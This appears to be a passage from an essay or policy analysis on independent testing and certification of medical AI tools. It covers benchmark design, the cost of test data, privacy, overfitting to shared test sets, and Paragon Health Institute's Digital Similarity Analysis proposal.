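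Face recognition is also unusually easy to test independently. Testers can usually use fingerprints or identity documents to establish whether two photographs show the same person, without looking at the faces. No earlier decision prevents them from learning the answer, and small groups are less of a problem because every photograph can be compared with every other. Photographs of 1,000 people yield 499,500 pairs of different people, although these pairs are not fully independent. Some distortions remain because NIST had to use country of birth in place of race for some of its photographs, and because a program that does well on posed photographs may do much worse on blurred images from a street camera.

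### What an independent medical test would change

An independent medical test would prevent several problems that arise when companies test their own products. A developer could not pick the hospital that gave the best result or train on the test cases. It also could not drop blurry images or leave out groups for which its tool did badly. If the test body collected data from enough patients, it could also measure performance for groups that no single company's study covers well.

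Official testing would not correct wrong labels. If the test body took its diagnoses from hospital records, a tool that missed the same patients the doctors missed could score higher than one that found them. The official ranking would then favor the developer of the worse tool across the whole market.

Treatment can also hide the outcome a tool predicted. Suppose Obermeyer's tool warns that a patient's heart may stop, and a doctor implants a defibrillator that later restarts it. A test that checked only deaths would count that correct warning as a mistake, because the patient survived. The tester would need the defibrillator's records to see that the heart had stopped. Obermeyer accepts that only a randomised trial can show whether a tool improves patients' health.

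### Cost, privacy and burden

Good test data are expensive. A study large enough to tell a sensitivity of 85% in one group from 80% in another might need 36,000 images. At five minutes an image, experts would need 3,000 hours to label them. That might be too expensive for one company, but if ten companies with similar products shared the test set, each would need to cover only 300 hours. This is the best economic argument for a common test body.

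Sharing a test set has its own risk, because developers can learn from their scores even if they never see the images. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of a tool, each with a true sensitivity of 85%, to a test with 196 sick people. If the versions make independent errors, chance alone will give the best of them a score of about 90%. The effect would be smaller in practice, because real versions of one tool would make many of the same errors. A test body should still limit submissions and replace its cases regularly, which adds to the cost.

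Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* raises further objections to certification by outside bodies. The certifier would need data from many kinds of patients and scanners, and specialists in every field to label them. It would have to repeat the work whenever a maker updated its software. The institute expects rural hospitals to struggle with the price, which could widen the gap between them and richer health systems. Whether the gap widens depends on who pays for certification. If a public body published its results free of charge, a small hospital that can't run its own evaluation would have more to gain than a large one that can.

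Privacy is a harder problem, since a body that tests for bias has to hold medical records together with details such as race. Obermeyer spent ten years assembling data for the research on cardiac death and eventually worked with collaborators in Sweden, where access was easier despite European privacy law. He proposes keeping the records in secure computer systems, letting approved users work on them there, and punishing misuse severely. Developers could send their software to the data, as they do with NIST, so the records would never have to leave, though patients would still have to trust whoever runs the system.

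Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act imposes too many requirements on high-risk systems and that the July amendment postponed the problem without fixing it. The complaint has some force against rules that demand documents nobody outside the company will read, but less against a test that could replace some of those documents, or against relabelling a few hundred cases, which costs little compared with building the tool.

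### Comparing each patient with the data

The Paragon Health Institute prefers checking whether a device suits each patient to certifying the device as a whole. Its proposal, Digital Similarity Analysis, is a voluntary tool that compares a patient's image with the images used to train and test the device. It would combine several measures, including the image's similarity to the training data as a whole and to the most similar test image. Similarity to the test data would count for more, because the device's performance was measured on those images. If the image is an outlier, the doctor can decide not to use the device, get a second opinion on its answer, or give that answer less weight.

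The institute's best argument is that broad demographic groups are a crude guide to whether a device will work. An older woman's X-ray may look like thousands of others in the training data even if few came from older women, and a young man's may look unusual because of the scanner. This fits the finding by Alloula and colleagues that a group's share of the data matters only when a model represents that group's cases differently. The check could also spare some patients from blanket exclusion. The institute discusses a proposal by Vandersluis and Savulescu to withhold a tool from groups for whom it is likely to work badly, and notes that this would deny it to many people it could help.

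The method is still a hypothesis, and the institute acknowledges that an unusual image doesn't mean the device will fail. If patients from a neglected group more often have unusual images, their doctors will more often decide not to rely on the device. That is safer than using a wrong answer, but those patients benefit less from the technology, and makers could face less pressure to collect better data.

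A device can also fail on a typical image. In the archive of 10,000 X-rays where the sickest patients were scanned on a portable machine, 8,200 images came from the ordinary machine, and 100 of those showed a pneumothorax. The model had learned only to recognise the portable machine. If a new patient with a pneumothorax were scanned on the ordinary machine, the X-ray would look much like thousands of images in the archive. The similarity check would not flag it, and the model would mark the patient as healthy.
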